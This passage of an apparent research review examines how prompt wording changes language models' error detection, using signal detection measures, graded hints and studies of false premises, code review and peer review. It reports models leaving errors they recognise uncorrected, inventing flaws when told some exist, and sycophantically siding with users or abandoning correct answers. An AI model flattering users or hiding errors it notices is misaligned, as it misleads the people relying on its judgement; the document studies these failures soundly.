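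Rewording the ordinary request in a formal or concise style changed detection by at most 2.7 points in the three models the group tried. That is much smaller than the 26 to 70 points gained from an instruction to check in PCBench, although the two sets of questions differ. The five models whose reasoning the group could read identified an average of 47 percent of the flaws in their reasoning, but mentioned 28 percent in their final answers. The highest scorer overall, Qwen3-VL-235B, pointed out 60.0 percent of the flaws, but in a separate test it also objected to 18.8 percent of valid questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out 40.2 percent and objected to only 1.6 percent of the valid ones.

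The rest of the request can also make a model less likely to report an error it can detect. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false premises. One prompt asked for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car came out in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when the question stood alone, but left it uncorrected when the user claimed to be writing a literature review and asked for formal prose and nothing beyond the outline.

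GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the premises when they stood alone and 10.0 percent inside such tasks. The second figure overstates the problem, because a premise counted as uncorrected if the model accepted it in any of up to ten versions of the task. In a separate test, putting the premise inside a task raised the share that GPT-5.1 accepted without reservation from 0.7 to 30.0 percent. Chen and colleagues also tested each part of the task separately on six models. A line about the user's background added only 0.4 points on average, while a line discouraging extra comment added 10.1 and a length limit added 8.9. Many of these models were therefore doing as the user asked, and their failure to mention the error is poor evidence that they had missed it.

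Asking a model to check for errors does not guarantee that it will look for them. When Qwen3.5-9B was instructed to check facts, it corrected 20.5 percent of 134 false premises that it had accepted inside a task. The same instruction did not help LLaMA3.1-8B, which corrected 39.6 percent without it and 38.1 percent with it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. Its prompt told two models to check after each step whether the result was what they expected. Detection of faulty results rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, and chance could easily explain both changes. The paper suggests that a general instruction has less effect when the model is also carrying out a plan. The models in PCBench, by contrast, were given only a short problem.

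### Naming the comparisons to make

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi went a step further than asking for a check, and told models which parts of a document to compare. The documents were 55 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, too recent for the models to have seen in training. Alharbi planted 145 errors in them, left the contradicting evidence in place, and verified that a reviewer could detect each one. There were three broad groups:

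- numbers and statistical claims, such as changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results;
- reversed statements, such as writing that accuracy gets worse with depth when the tables show it improving;
- descriptions of figures that no longer match the figures.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), reviewed the papers. The ordinary prompt asked for a peer review. The other prompt added an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the images. Alharbi also varied whether the models saw the figures and what the paper disclosed about its authors. The models wrote every review three times, for a total of 1,980 reviews under each prompt. A review got credit for an error only if it identified both the place and the problem.

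The cross-checking instruction raised detection from 12.1 to 22.2 percent. The table gives the rates for each model and for the three kinds of error on which the models differed most or failed completely.

| Errors and prompt | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, ordinary prompt | 11% | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| All errors, cross-checking prompt | 22% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
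| Invalid statistical claims, ordinary prompt | 28% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Contradictory numbers, ordinary prompt | 1% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
| Reversed trends, ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models did best on invalid statistical claims. A typical one says a method is significantly better and then gives "p = 0.08", although usually only values below 0.05 count as significant. That contradiction is contained in one sentence, whereas finding a wrong number or a reversed trend requires comparing passages that may be pages apart. An ordinary request for a review seldom led Qwen to do that. Pixtral did second best on contradictory numbers.

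Alharbi reports the kinds of error only for the ordinary prompt, so the data can't confirm that the instruction worked by getting the models to make the comparisons it named. If detection rose mainly for contradictory numbers and figure descriptions, then naming the comparisons mattered. If it rose just as much for reversed conclusions, which the instruction didn't mention, then the models had probably become more thorough or more critical in general. Alharbi also didn't run the cross-checking prompt on unaltered papers, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. That rate could have risen too, as it did in *Critical or Compliant?* when a prompt said to look for missing premises.

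Even with the instruction, the models missed 78 percent of the errors. The prompt named a type of comparison, but a paper may contain a hundred numbers, so the models still had a lot to search. They were also far from the strongest models of the time. Pixtral Large dates from November 2024, well before Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the results of Google's reviewing tool. The 22.2 percent is therefore a poor guide to current reviewing systems. The near-doubling is better evidence of the instruction's effect, because both prompts were tested on the same models with the same errors, but a stronger model that already cross-checks numbers without being told might gain much less.

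### Does a targeted prompt give away the answer?

A sceptic could object that an evaluator who asks whether the injury figures favour acute exposure has already done the difficult part, because the model then only has to answer that they don't.

The objection is partly right, but it conflates two kinds of help. A targeted prompt tells the model what sort of criticism the evaluator wants, which is harmless because tests of causal reasoning are not meant to test whether a model can guess the evaluator's wishes. The prompt may also spare the model from searching for the error, and whether that matters depends on what the evaluator claims the model can do. Judging whether given figures favour one cause over another does not require a search. But searching is a large part of catching such a mistake in a manuscript, so passing a check with a targeted prompt is weak evidence that a model can do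 that.

The objection is strongest when the task is hard because the model has to search for the error, which is sometimes clearly the case. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of the time were bad at finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even unambiguous ones, but could generally correct a mistake when told where it was. A test that gave the location would have missed this weakness.

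Other kinds of help still require the model to find the error itself. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes tests in which models were given the correct solution alongside a student's wrong one and, as the title indicates, still had trouble locating the error. So a prompt can contain a lot of information without revealing what the model needs to find.

More recent evidence comes from computer security. *Antaeus* (2026), named after a system that looks for flaws in a program's logic, compares ways of searching a codebase for them. In one arrangement, a model analysed every function (a self-contained block of code) in turn. In another, agents built on Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 explored the code for themselves. The function-by-function method found a confirmed flaw again in as many as 81 percent of repeated runs on average, while the figure for every agent was below 60 percent.

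The agents looked at only some of the functions. Giving them a ranked list of suspicious functions led them to examine more, but they made mistaken reports and didn't reach the functions that contained the flaws. The function-by-function method made the results much more repeatable just by ensuring that the model looked at every function, without telling it which one was faulty. These figures measure how consistently a method finds the same flaws, not what share of all flaws it finds.

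Cutting a text into pieces can also make the task harder. *DREA* (2026) points out that a security flaw may involve several functions or files, so a model that sees only one function may lack the evidence it needs. Similarly, a model given only the concluding paragraph of the cabin-fumes argument would lack the injury figures it needs. An evaluator who wants to test the model's reasoning without making it search for the error should therefore leave the whole text in the prompt and say where to look.

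An evaluator could find out how much of a model's difficulty is due to searching by changing the position of the flaw. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divided financial documents into three parts and found that models detected errors best near the end, less well near the beginning and worst in the middle. The same flaw could therefore go at the end of one copy of a document and in the middle of another. If searching is the obstacle, moving the flaw to the middle should lower the score for "List any errors" more than the score for a question that names the passage.

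### Graded hints

*Graded hints* are a series of prompts that each reveal a little more, from saying nothing about errors to pointing to the exact sentence. An evaluator can use them to see where the model begins to succeed. Teachers do something similar. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) arranges a programming tutor's help in eight levels. The lowest is encouragement with no new content. At higher levels, the tutor points to the relevant concept, then asks a leading question about the next step, then describes the approach in words. At the highest level, it gives the full solution.

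For the cabin-fumes argument the levels might be these:

| Level | Prompt | What the model may have lacked at the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Summarise the argument. | |
| 1 | List any errors in the argument. | a request to look for errors |
| 2 | Check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. | attention to that step |
| 3 | Check whether the evidence favours acute over chronic exposure. | the rival explanation |
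| 4 | Check whether the injury figures in the third paragraph favour acute over chronic exposure. | the place to look |

Each prompt should go into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The evaluator also needs many arguments of the same kind to get a rate for each level. Suppose a model scores 5, 20, 25, 70 and 75 percent. The largest rise, from 25 to 70 percent, comes at level 4, when the prompt mentions chronic exposure. So the model can usually make the comparison, but it seldom brings up the rival explanation on its own, and telling it where to look helps little. A model that scored 30 percent at level 4 would more likely have trouble with the inference itself.

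A longer or more emphatic prompt may change the answer whatever it reveals, so each level needs a comparison. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, worked with questions that have an unstated requirement. A well-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash nearby. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers wrote hints at four levels above the plain question, each with three control prompts that changed the wording without giving the hint. They define the minimum effective hint level as the lowest level *i* at which

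accuracy with hint *i* − highest accuracy among the controls for level *i* > 0.10.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4 reached this margin at the third level. Models that already leaned towards assuming a hidden requirement reached it at the second.

In their main test, with 14 models and 100 scenarios, the researchers compared a hint that stated the requirement with a neutral sentence of similar length. GPT-5.4 was right 82.2 percent of the time with neither, 93.8 percent with the hint and 72.3 percent with the neutral sentence. The hint's gain is 11.6 points over the plain question but 21.5 over the neutral sentence. An evaluator should report both, because the neutral sentence lowered accuracy in all 14 models. Gemini 3 Pro barely gained from the hint, going from 90.7 to 91.0 percent, so its results don't support the researchers' use of it as proof that emphasis alone can account for a large gain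 from a hint.

Their other comparison is more worrying for anyone who uses hints. They asked the same questions with the hidden requirement removed, for example by having the user only want to buy a voucher at the car wash. Telling ten models to list the preconditions before answering raised accuracy by about 4 points where the requirement applied and lowered it by about 42 where it didn't. The instruction had mostly led the models to assume a requirement. Similarly, a model that answers level 3 correctly for the flawed argument may give the same answer when the evidence does favour one kind of exposure. Every level therefore needs clean controls as well as flawed texts.

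Hints still help recent models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested two models on 40 puzzles that people had posted online with hints. When the hints were removed, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. Nearly all of the drop came from puzzles with two or more hints, where the scores fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points. On puzzles with one hint, removing it lowered scores by at most 4.8 points. One hint may seldom be enough, but people may also add a second hint when nobody can solve a puzzle, so the puzzles with several hints may have been harder to begin with.

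The benchmark also included 215 puzzles without hints, which the models attempted twice with identical prompts. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points, but the answers to between 9 and 13 puzzles went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. An evaluator who tries each level once on a single argument could easily mistake such a change for the effect of a hint.

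Scores can even fall as the hints become more specific. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 40 cases in which a hint about a picture turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most often, the hint had directed the model to something prominent in the foreground that didn't help answer the question. In other cases, the hint was sound but the model still got the answer wrong. If a model does worse at level 4 than at level 3, the evaluator should first check that the third paragraph is the right place to look.

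## Detecting errors and being ready to report them

A prompt can raise a model's hit rate by helping the model tell flawed texts from sound ones or by making it complain more about both. Alharbi's cross-checking instruction nearly doubled the hit rate, but Alharbi ran no clean controls with it, so the gain could have come from either effect. An evaluator who has both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can separate the two effects with a method psychologists developed for perception experiments.

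### Sensitivity and threshold

The method, signal detection theory, assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence of an error, or "suspicion" for short. Sound texts produce varying amounts. Flawed texts produce more on average, but some of them look less suspicious than some sound ones. The model reports an error when the suspicion exceeds a certain level, its *response threshold*. Its *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average flawed text and the average sound one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

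d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A model is slow to report errors when c is positive and quick to report them when c is negative.

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. The same difference in percentage points changes z more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.25, while going from 89 to 99 percent adds 1.1.

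A model that reports the planted flaw in 75 percent of flawed texts and objects to 15 percent of clean ones has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.71 and a c of 0.18. If a new prompt only lowered the threshold until the model caught 90 percent of the flaws, d′ would stay at 1.71 and false alarms would rise to about 33 percent. If the hit rate instead reached 90 percent while false alarms stayed at 15 percent, the prompt would have helped the model tell flawed texts from clean ones.

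### Three ways of asking about a missing premise

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues measured both rates under three prompts. Their texts were step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictures. They planted errors of three kinds: an omission, where they removed a premise that the judgement needed; a contradiction, where they reversed a claim; and a hallucination, where they added a detail that wasn't in the picture. A judge model then examined the explanations:

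- The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.
- The taxonomy prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which of them, if any, was present.
- The omission-targeted prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

The table gives their rates, with the d′ that follows from each pair of rates in brackets.

| Prompt | False alarms on clean texts | Omissions reported | Contradictions reported | Hallucinations reported |
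|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% (0.35) | 75% (1.52) | 82% (1.76) |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% (1.65) | 98% (2.90) | 99% (3.17) |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% (1.28) | 82% (0.92) | 80% (0.84) |

With the generic prompt, the judge could hardly distinguish an explanation with a missing premise from a complete one. The taxonomy prompt made it much better at this without making it flag error-free texts more often. If that prompt had only lowered the judge's threshold for reporting an error, a hit rate of 79 percent would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 68 percent.

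The omission-targeted prompt detected the most omissions, but the extra 11 points came with 30 more points of false alarms, and c for omissions fell from 0.02 to −0.64. The judge also reported fewer contradictions and hallucinations than with the taxonomy prompt, even though it flagged more clean texts. Park and colleagues suggest that the judge over-applied the category the prompt emphasized.

The threshold for reporting omissions, c, fell from 0.67 with the generic prompt to 0.02 with the taxonomy prompt, but the judge was no more likely to object to a clean text. The value fell because c is measured from the midpoint between the distributions for clean and flawed texts, and that midpoint moved when flawed texts became easier to distinguish. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt has made a model more fault-finding should look at the false-alarm rate first.

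The formulas assume that the judge's suspicion varies as much among flawed texts as among sound ones, which may be false. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. When the variation is equal, lowering the threshold raises z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) by the same amount. In Cacioli's data, z(hit rate) rose by only 0.52 to 0.84 for each unit increase in z(false-alarm rate). Between the taxonomy prompt and the omission-targeted prompt, z(hit rate) for omissions rises from 0.81 to 1.28 while z(false-alarm rate) rises by 0.84, a ratio of about 0.56, which is within Cacioli's range. So the judge may discriminate equally well under both prompts, and the drop in d′ from 1.65 to 1.28 may come from the formula's assumption of equal variation. The taxonomy prompt's advantage over the generic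 one doesn't depend on any such assumption, because it produced more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

Park and colleagues don't give the number of texts in this comparison. With 100 of each kind, the difference between 1.65 and 1.28 would have a margin of error of about 0.57 either way, so it could be chance. The difference between 0.35 and 1.65 would be far too large to be chance.

They also don't say whether a hit had to name the right kind of error. If it did, the judge could notice a contradiction, call it an omission and get no credit, which might explain the drop in the last row. Any objection to a clean text would presumably still count as a false alarm, so hits would be counted more strictly than false alarms and d′ would be too low.

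The comparison also favours the taxonomy prompt. Before the experiment, GPT-5.2 screened the clean explanations with the same taxonomy, and a judge checked that each altered explanation contained the intended error and no other. Human annotators checked the clean texts and a sample of the altered ones, so the labels are probably mostly right. But the screening will have removed some texts that a judge with the taxonomy would have misjudged, and no equivalent screening was done with the other two prompts.

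Park and colleagues conclude that what a model catches depends partly on whether its operator already suspects that type of error. This is awkward for anyone who uses models to check reasoning, since the most dangerous errors may be the ones nobody has thought of. Their results are a little more encouraging, because an operator using the taxonomy prompt doesn't have to suspect an omission in particular, only include it in a list of three error types. However, those were exactly the types they had planted, so the experiment doesn't show how the judge would treat a fourth.

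Human readers also had thresholds for reporting errors. Park and colleagues asked 800 people the generic question about one explanation each. Overall, people reported errors in 15.5 percent of clean explanations and 39.4 percent of those with an omission, for a d′ of about 0.75. When the explanation ended in the verdict the benchmark counted as correct, they reported errors in 4 percent of clean texts and 31 percent of those with omissions. When it ended in the other verdict, the rates were 27 and 48 percent. The hit rate was 17 points higher with the wrong verdict, but d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. Some of the people who reported errors in "clean" explanations with a wrong verdict may have been right, since something in the reasoning must have gone wrong to produce it. Still, an evaluator who saw only the hit rates would think that a wrong verdict had made people better at spotting omissions.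 Presenting a text as the work of someone the user dislikes may affect a model's threshold in a similar way.

### When most texts are sound

In a test, half of the texts may be flawed. In ordinary use the share may be much lower, and false alarms then matter more. Suppose a judge with the rates above reads 1,000 explanations, of which 100 have a missing premise and 900 are sound.

| Prompt | Flawed texts reported | Sound texts reported | Flawed texts missed | Share of reports that are correct |
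|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31 | 180 | 69 | 15% |
| Taxonomy | 79 | 180 | 21 | 31% |
| Omission-targeted | 90 | 450 | 10 | 17% |

Even with the best of the three prompts, more than two thirds of the reports are mistaken. If half of the texts were flawed, 61, 80 and 64 percent of the reports would be correct for the three prompts, respectively.

The omission-targeted prompt yields 11 more detections of flawed texts than the taxonomy prompt, but also 270 more mistaken reports. It is the better choice only if missing a flaw is at least 25 times as bad as having to check a mistaken report, which could be true for an aircraft maintenance manual but is unlikely for an essay.

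In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 read transcripts of AI agents' work to look for signs of problems in the benchmarks. On one criterion, it had a hit rate of 74 percent and a false-alarm rate of 11 percent, which gives a d′ of about 1.9, higher than the taxonomy prompt's figure for omissions. But only 16 percent of its reports were correct, which implies that about 3 percent of the transcripts had the problem. Because so few did, the 16 percent estimate is uncertain, with a range of 7 to 27 percent.

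### Prompts that take a flaw for granted

The question "Is there a flaw in this argument?" allows the model to answer no, but "Find the flaws in this argument" presupposes that there are some, so a model given a sound argument can comply only by inventing one. If a model given the second prompt reports a flaw that isn't there, the evaluator can't tell whether it misjudged the argument or was just following the instruction.

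The presupposition should mainly affect the threshold, because it gives the model no help with the text. Telling a model that a text contains errors is like telling it that 100 percent of the texts do, and experiments in which the prompt gave a percentage support this expectation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI after being told what share of them were. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 percent moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. In the other 24 comparisons, the model gave the same answer to almost every text whatever the stated share. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared eight families of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, across 13 models and found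 that they affected the threshold more than sensitivity.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, compared a prompt that asked whether a text had errors with one that said it did and told the model to find them. Six models read 123 passages, each with three to seven grammatical errors. Saying that the text had errors significantly raised the number reported by only two of the models, by about 0.6 per passage in each. GPT-5.4 already reported seven errors too many on average when the prompt only asked whether there were any.

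Stating a number had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage had exactly two more errors than it really did, or two fewer. The GPT and Claude models' error counts changed by 3.3 to 3.7 between the two prompts, out of a possible four, while the two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first found only "theirselves". When told that there were six, it repeated that correction and added five baseless ones, including four about spaces that weren't there, but found none of the other three real errors.

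All of Yang's passages contained errors, so the experiment can't show how often a presupposition leads a model to object to an error-free text. The nearest evidence comes from computer code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a requirement and a program and asked whether the program met it. Each program came in a correct and a buggy version. In the shortest prompt, they asked only for "yes" or "no". In the longest, they asked for the same verdict first and then, if it was "no", an explanation and corrected code. They count a rejected correct program as a false negative, which is a false alarm in this report's terms. The table converts their results for one set of 164 program pairs, with the short prompt first and the long one second. Because z is infinite at 100 percent, d′ and c are calculated from rates adjusted by adding half a program to each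 count and one to each total.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% → 100% | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.6 → −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% → 99.4% | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.6 → 2.7 | −0.6 → −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% → 95.1% | 35.9% → 48.8% | 1.8 → 1.7 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
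| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% → 93.9% | 57.3% → 84.1% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |

All five models caught more bugs with the long prompt, but none became clearly better at telling buggy programs from correct ones. GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. Writing an explanation can't have caused this change, because the models had to give the verdict first. One possible reason is that most of the long prompt concerns what to do with a faulty program, which may suggest that the program is faulty. An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), also warns that detailed prompts may bias models towards finding faults.

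Asking for an explanation without a correction had less consistent effects. It raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate to 58.5 percent but lowered Mistral's from 35.9 to 31.1 percent, and Mistral's hit rate fell too. Most of these models are now old, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

Jin and Chen classified the reasons for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48 percent, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. In 14 percent, the model had added a requirement that wasn't in the description. A few of these requirements may be reasonable readings of a vague description, so a prompt may also change what the model treats as an error.

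In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether answers to factual questions contained hallucinations. One prompt told the judge to count anything that a short reference answer didn't support. Another told it to count only contradictions of the reference and specific false claims, which was the definition their human annotators used. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the second prompt brought the verdicts closer to the annotators' and made false alarms a smaller share of the judge's mistakes. But with the first prompt, the judge had been right to flag true details missing from the reference, because the prompt defined those as errors. The change in verdicts therefore can't simply be read as a higher threshold for reporting errors. An evaluator should compare d′ across prompts only if the prompts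 define an error in the same way.

Neither Yang nor Jin and Chen compared "find the flaws" with "is there a flaw?" on the same flaw-free texts. An evaluator could do this with four prompts, using each wording with and without the sentence "If there are no flaws, say so." Comparing false alarms across the four would show how many more occur when the prompt presupposes a flaw, and how many of those the added sentence prevents. Including flawed texts as well would show whether permission to answer "none" also makes the model miss more real flaws.

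### Invalid objections in the Counterexample Game

Asking for a counterexample also implies that one exists. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models improve definitions of 20 everyday concepts, starting from simple ones such as "an activity done for fun" for a game. A model had to describe a realistic case that the definition got wrong, then a second instance of the model revised the definition to handle that case, and the process repeated. A good first objection to the definition of a game was that a professional poker player can be miserable and still be playing a game.

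When Anthropic's Opus 4.5 played both parts, it also rated the counterexamples, with these results:

- 69 percent of the first objections were valid.
- 42 to 50 percent of the second and third were.
- Only 17 to 30 percent were valid from the sixth onwards.

The model kept raising objections after it had run out of good ones. One objection was that a rural family's nearest neighbours, two miles away, aren't in "close proximity", although two miles can be close in the countryside. But the later definitions may still have had flaws that were harder to find, which could explain some of the decline in good objections. In a longer run with three other models, rated accuracy stopped improving after about two revisions, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95.

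Even those percentages are probably too high, because Opus was a lenient judge. Drucker and Mahowald, with three graduate students in philosophy, rated 60 of the counterexamples. They accepted 32 percent on average, while Opus accepted 60 percent of the same set. Opus disagreed with an individual rater 108 times, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. These counts imply that Opus accepted about 88 percent of the counterexamples that a rater accepted and 47 percent of those the rater rejected. If the human verdicts are right, Opus had a d′ of 1.2 and a c of −0.5.

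The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since the raters often disagreed. For example, four of the five denied that children's make-believe without rules is a game, while the fifth and Opus answered that it could be one. But Opus agreed with the majority of the raters about as well as the raters agreed among themselves. It differs from them in accepting objections more readily. An evaluator who used Opus to grade critiques would therefore give credit for many invalid ones, and would overestimate any model that produces many plausible objections.

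### Scoring flawed and correct solutions separately

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find errors in 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The model must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct, so it has an explicit option to report no error. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on the label, discarding about 30 percent.

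They score the flawed and the correct solutions separately and combine the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, which they call F1:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on correct) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it is low if either one is low. On school-level problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted every correct solution but located only 7.7 percent of the errors, for an F1 of 14.3. Llama 3.1 8B located 44.4 percent of the errors but accepted only 6.2 percent of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. An ordinary average would have given Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a score of 54, which is too high for a model that accepts nearly every solution.

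Two models can still have the same F1 while making different trade-offs between locating errors and accepting correct solutions. On olympiad problems, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 46.7. Llama 3.1 located 35.1 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 30.1 percent of the correct solutions, while Llama 3.3 located 31.0 percent and objected to only 5.9 percent. Most people who wanted a mathematics checker would prefer Llama 3.3, so it is better to report accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones as well as the F1.

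The two accuracies don't convert directly into d′. The false-alarm rate is 100 percent minus the accuracy on correct solutions, but the accuracy on flawed ones is stricter than a hit rate, because a model that objects to a flawed solution but names the wrong step gets no credit. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench. The model passed 97 of 100 correct solutions. It named the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed ones and came within one step in 94, so in at least nine of its 15 failures it had objected at almost the right place.

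These scores make outdated an argument that Zheng and colleagues cite from Huang and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that language models struggle to identify and correct errors in their reasoning without outside feedback. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini already scored close to Opus 5.5 on the same two parts of ProcessBench. However, the solutions in ProcessBench came from other models, and a model may treat its own reasoning differently.

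Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let the models continue. On school-level problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases even though their reasoning still contained the mistake and reached a wrong conclusion. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 percent of cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the original question, which suggests that the models were not just solving the problem again. An evaluator who counted only open corrections would conclude that these models almost never detect such mistakes.

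A reported error can make a model look more capable than it is, if the model objects to a flawed text for the wrong reason. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test that includes grammatical errors in several languages, contributors can check for this by correcting the error and asking the model again. If the model still objects, it was probably reacting to something else.

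## Saying who wrote the text and why it is being examined

A prompt can leave the text and the task alone and still change the social setting. An evaluator could ask "Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?" about the cabin-fumes argument and put any of these sentences in front:

- "I wrote this" may make the model less willing to disagree, or lead it to guess that the user wants encouragement.
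- "Someone I dislike wrote this", the forum participant's suggestion, may lead it to guess that the user wants objections.
- "Another model wrote this" may change how likely an error seems, and so how carefully the model checks and how readily it complains.
- "You wrote this" may make it reluctant to contradict itself.
- "This is a test" may change its effort, or its guess about what a grader rewards.

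None of these sentences helps a model work out what injury figures each kind of exposure would produce, so none should improve its ability. But they could lower its sensitivity as well as shift its threshold, for instance if the model expects sound work and so reads the text less closely.

### Agreeing with the user

Cheng, Yu and colleagues define *sycophancy* as the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when doing so makes the answer less correct. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) cites earlier findings that many chatbots give more positive feedback on things the user is invested in, and often abandon correct answers when challenged. It attributes this to training that favours the answers human raters prefer.

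Sycophancy may not be a single trait. *Syco-bench* has separate tests for siding with the user over a friend, drifting towards the user's position, favouring an idea because it is the user's, and playing along with delusions. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a low score on one is weak evidence of a low score on the others.

The largest recent experiment concerns opinions about facts. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 open-weight models. They presented each question alone, with a correct opinion or with a wrong one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model did best with correct opinions and worst with wrong ones.

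The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 percent. Seo and colleagues attribute this to presenting the opinion as shared between the user and the model. But the literal answer to the question is X, because the user has just said that "we" think so. Another wording kept "We think the answer is X" but asked "What do you think the answer is?" It must have lowered accuracy by at most 16 points, because the second most damaging wording, which credited the opinion to an expert, lowered it by 16. Much of the 29-point drop may therefore come from models answering the question as written.

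Other details hardly mattered. Accuracy differed by no more than 2 points whether the user claimed expertise in the subject, in another subject or in none. An opinion credited to ChatGPT swayed models less than one credited to a friend, an expert or an article. In four of the five model families in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), the assertive claim influenced the answer more than the speaker's credentials did. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that stated expertise had a negligible effect, though first-person opinions swayed models more than third-person ones. These results are consistent with Alharbi's finding that authors' prestige had no effect on error detection in peer review.

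### The user against a friend

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) shows that models can be biased against the user as well as towards them, so an evaluator can't correct for the bias by assuming that models always favour the user. Ben Natan and Tsur took 100 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and asked the model who had won a bet in which the user gave one answer and a friend gave the other. The table averages their results over the two orders in which the answers could appear.

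| How often the model sided with the user | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| when the user was right | 82.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 94.0% |
| when the user was wrong | 3.4% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 18.2% |

A neutral model would wrongly rule against the user as often as against the friend. When the user was right, Claude ruled against them 17 percent of the time, but when the friend was right, it ruled against the friend only 3 percent of the time. Claude therefore favored the friend, while Gemini favored the user. Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when flattering the user would harm a third person.

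They repeated every prompt 50 times and treated the repetitions as independent in their significance tests. But they had set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so the repetitions add little information and the effective sample size is closer to 100 questions. With a sample of that size, Claude's lean is still about three standard errors from zero, while GPT-4o's could well be due to chance.

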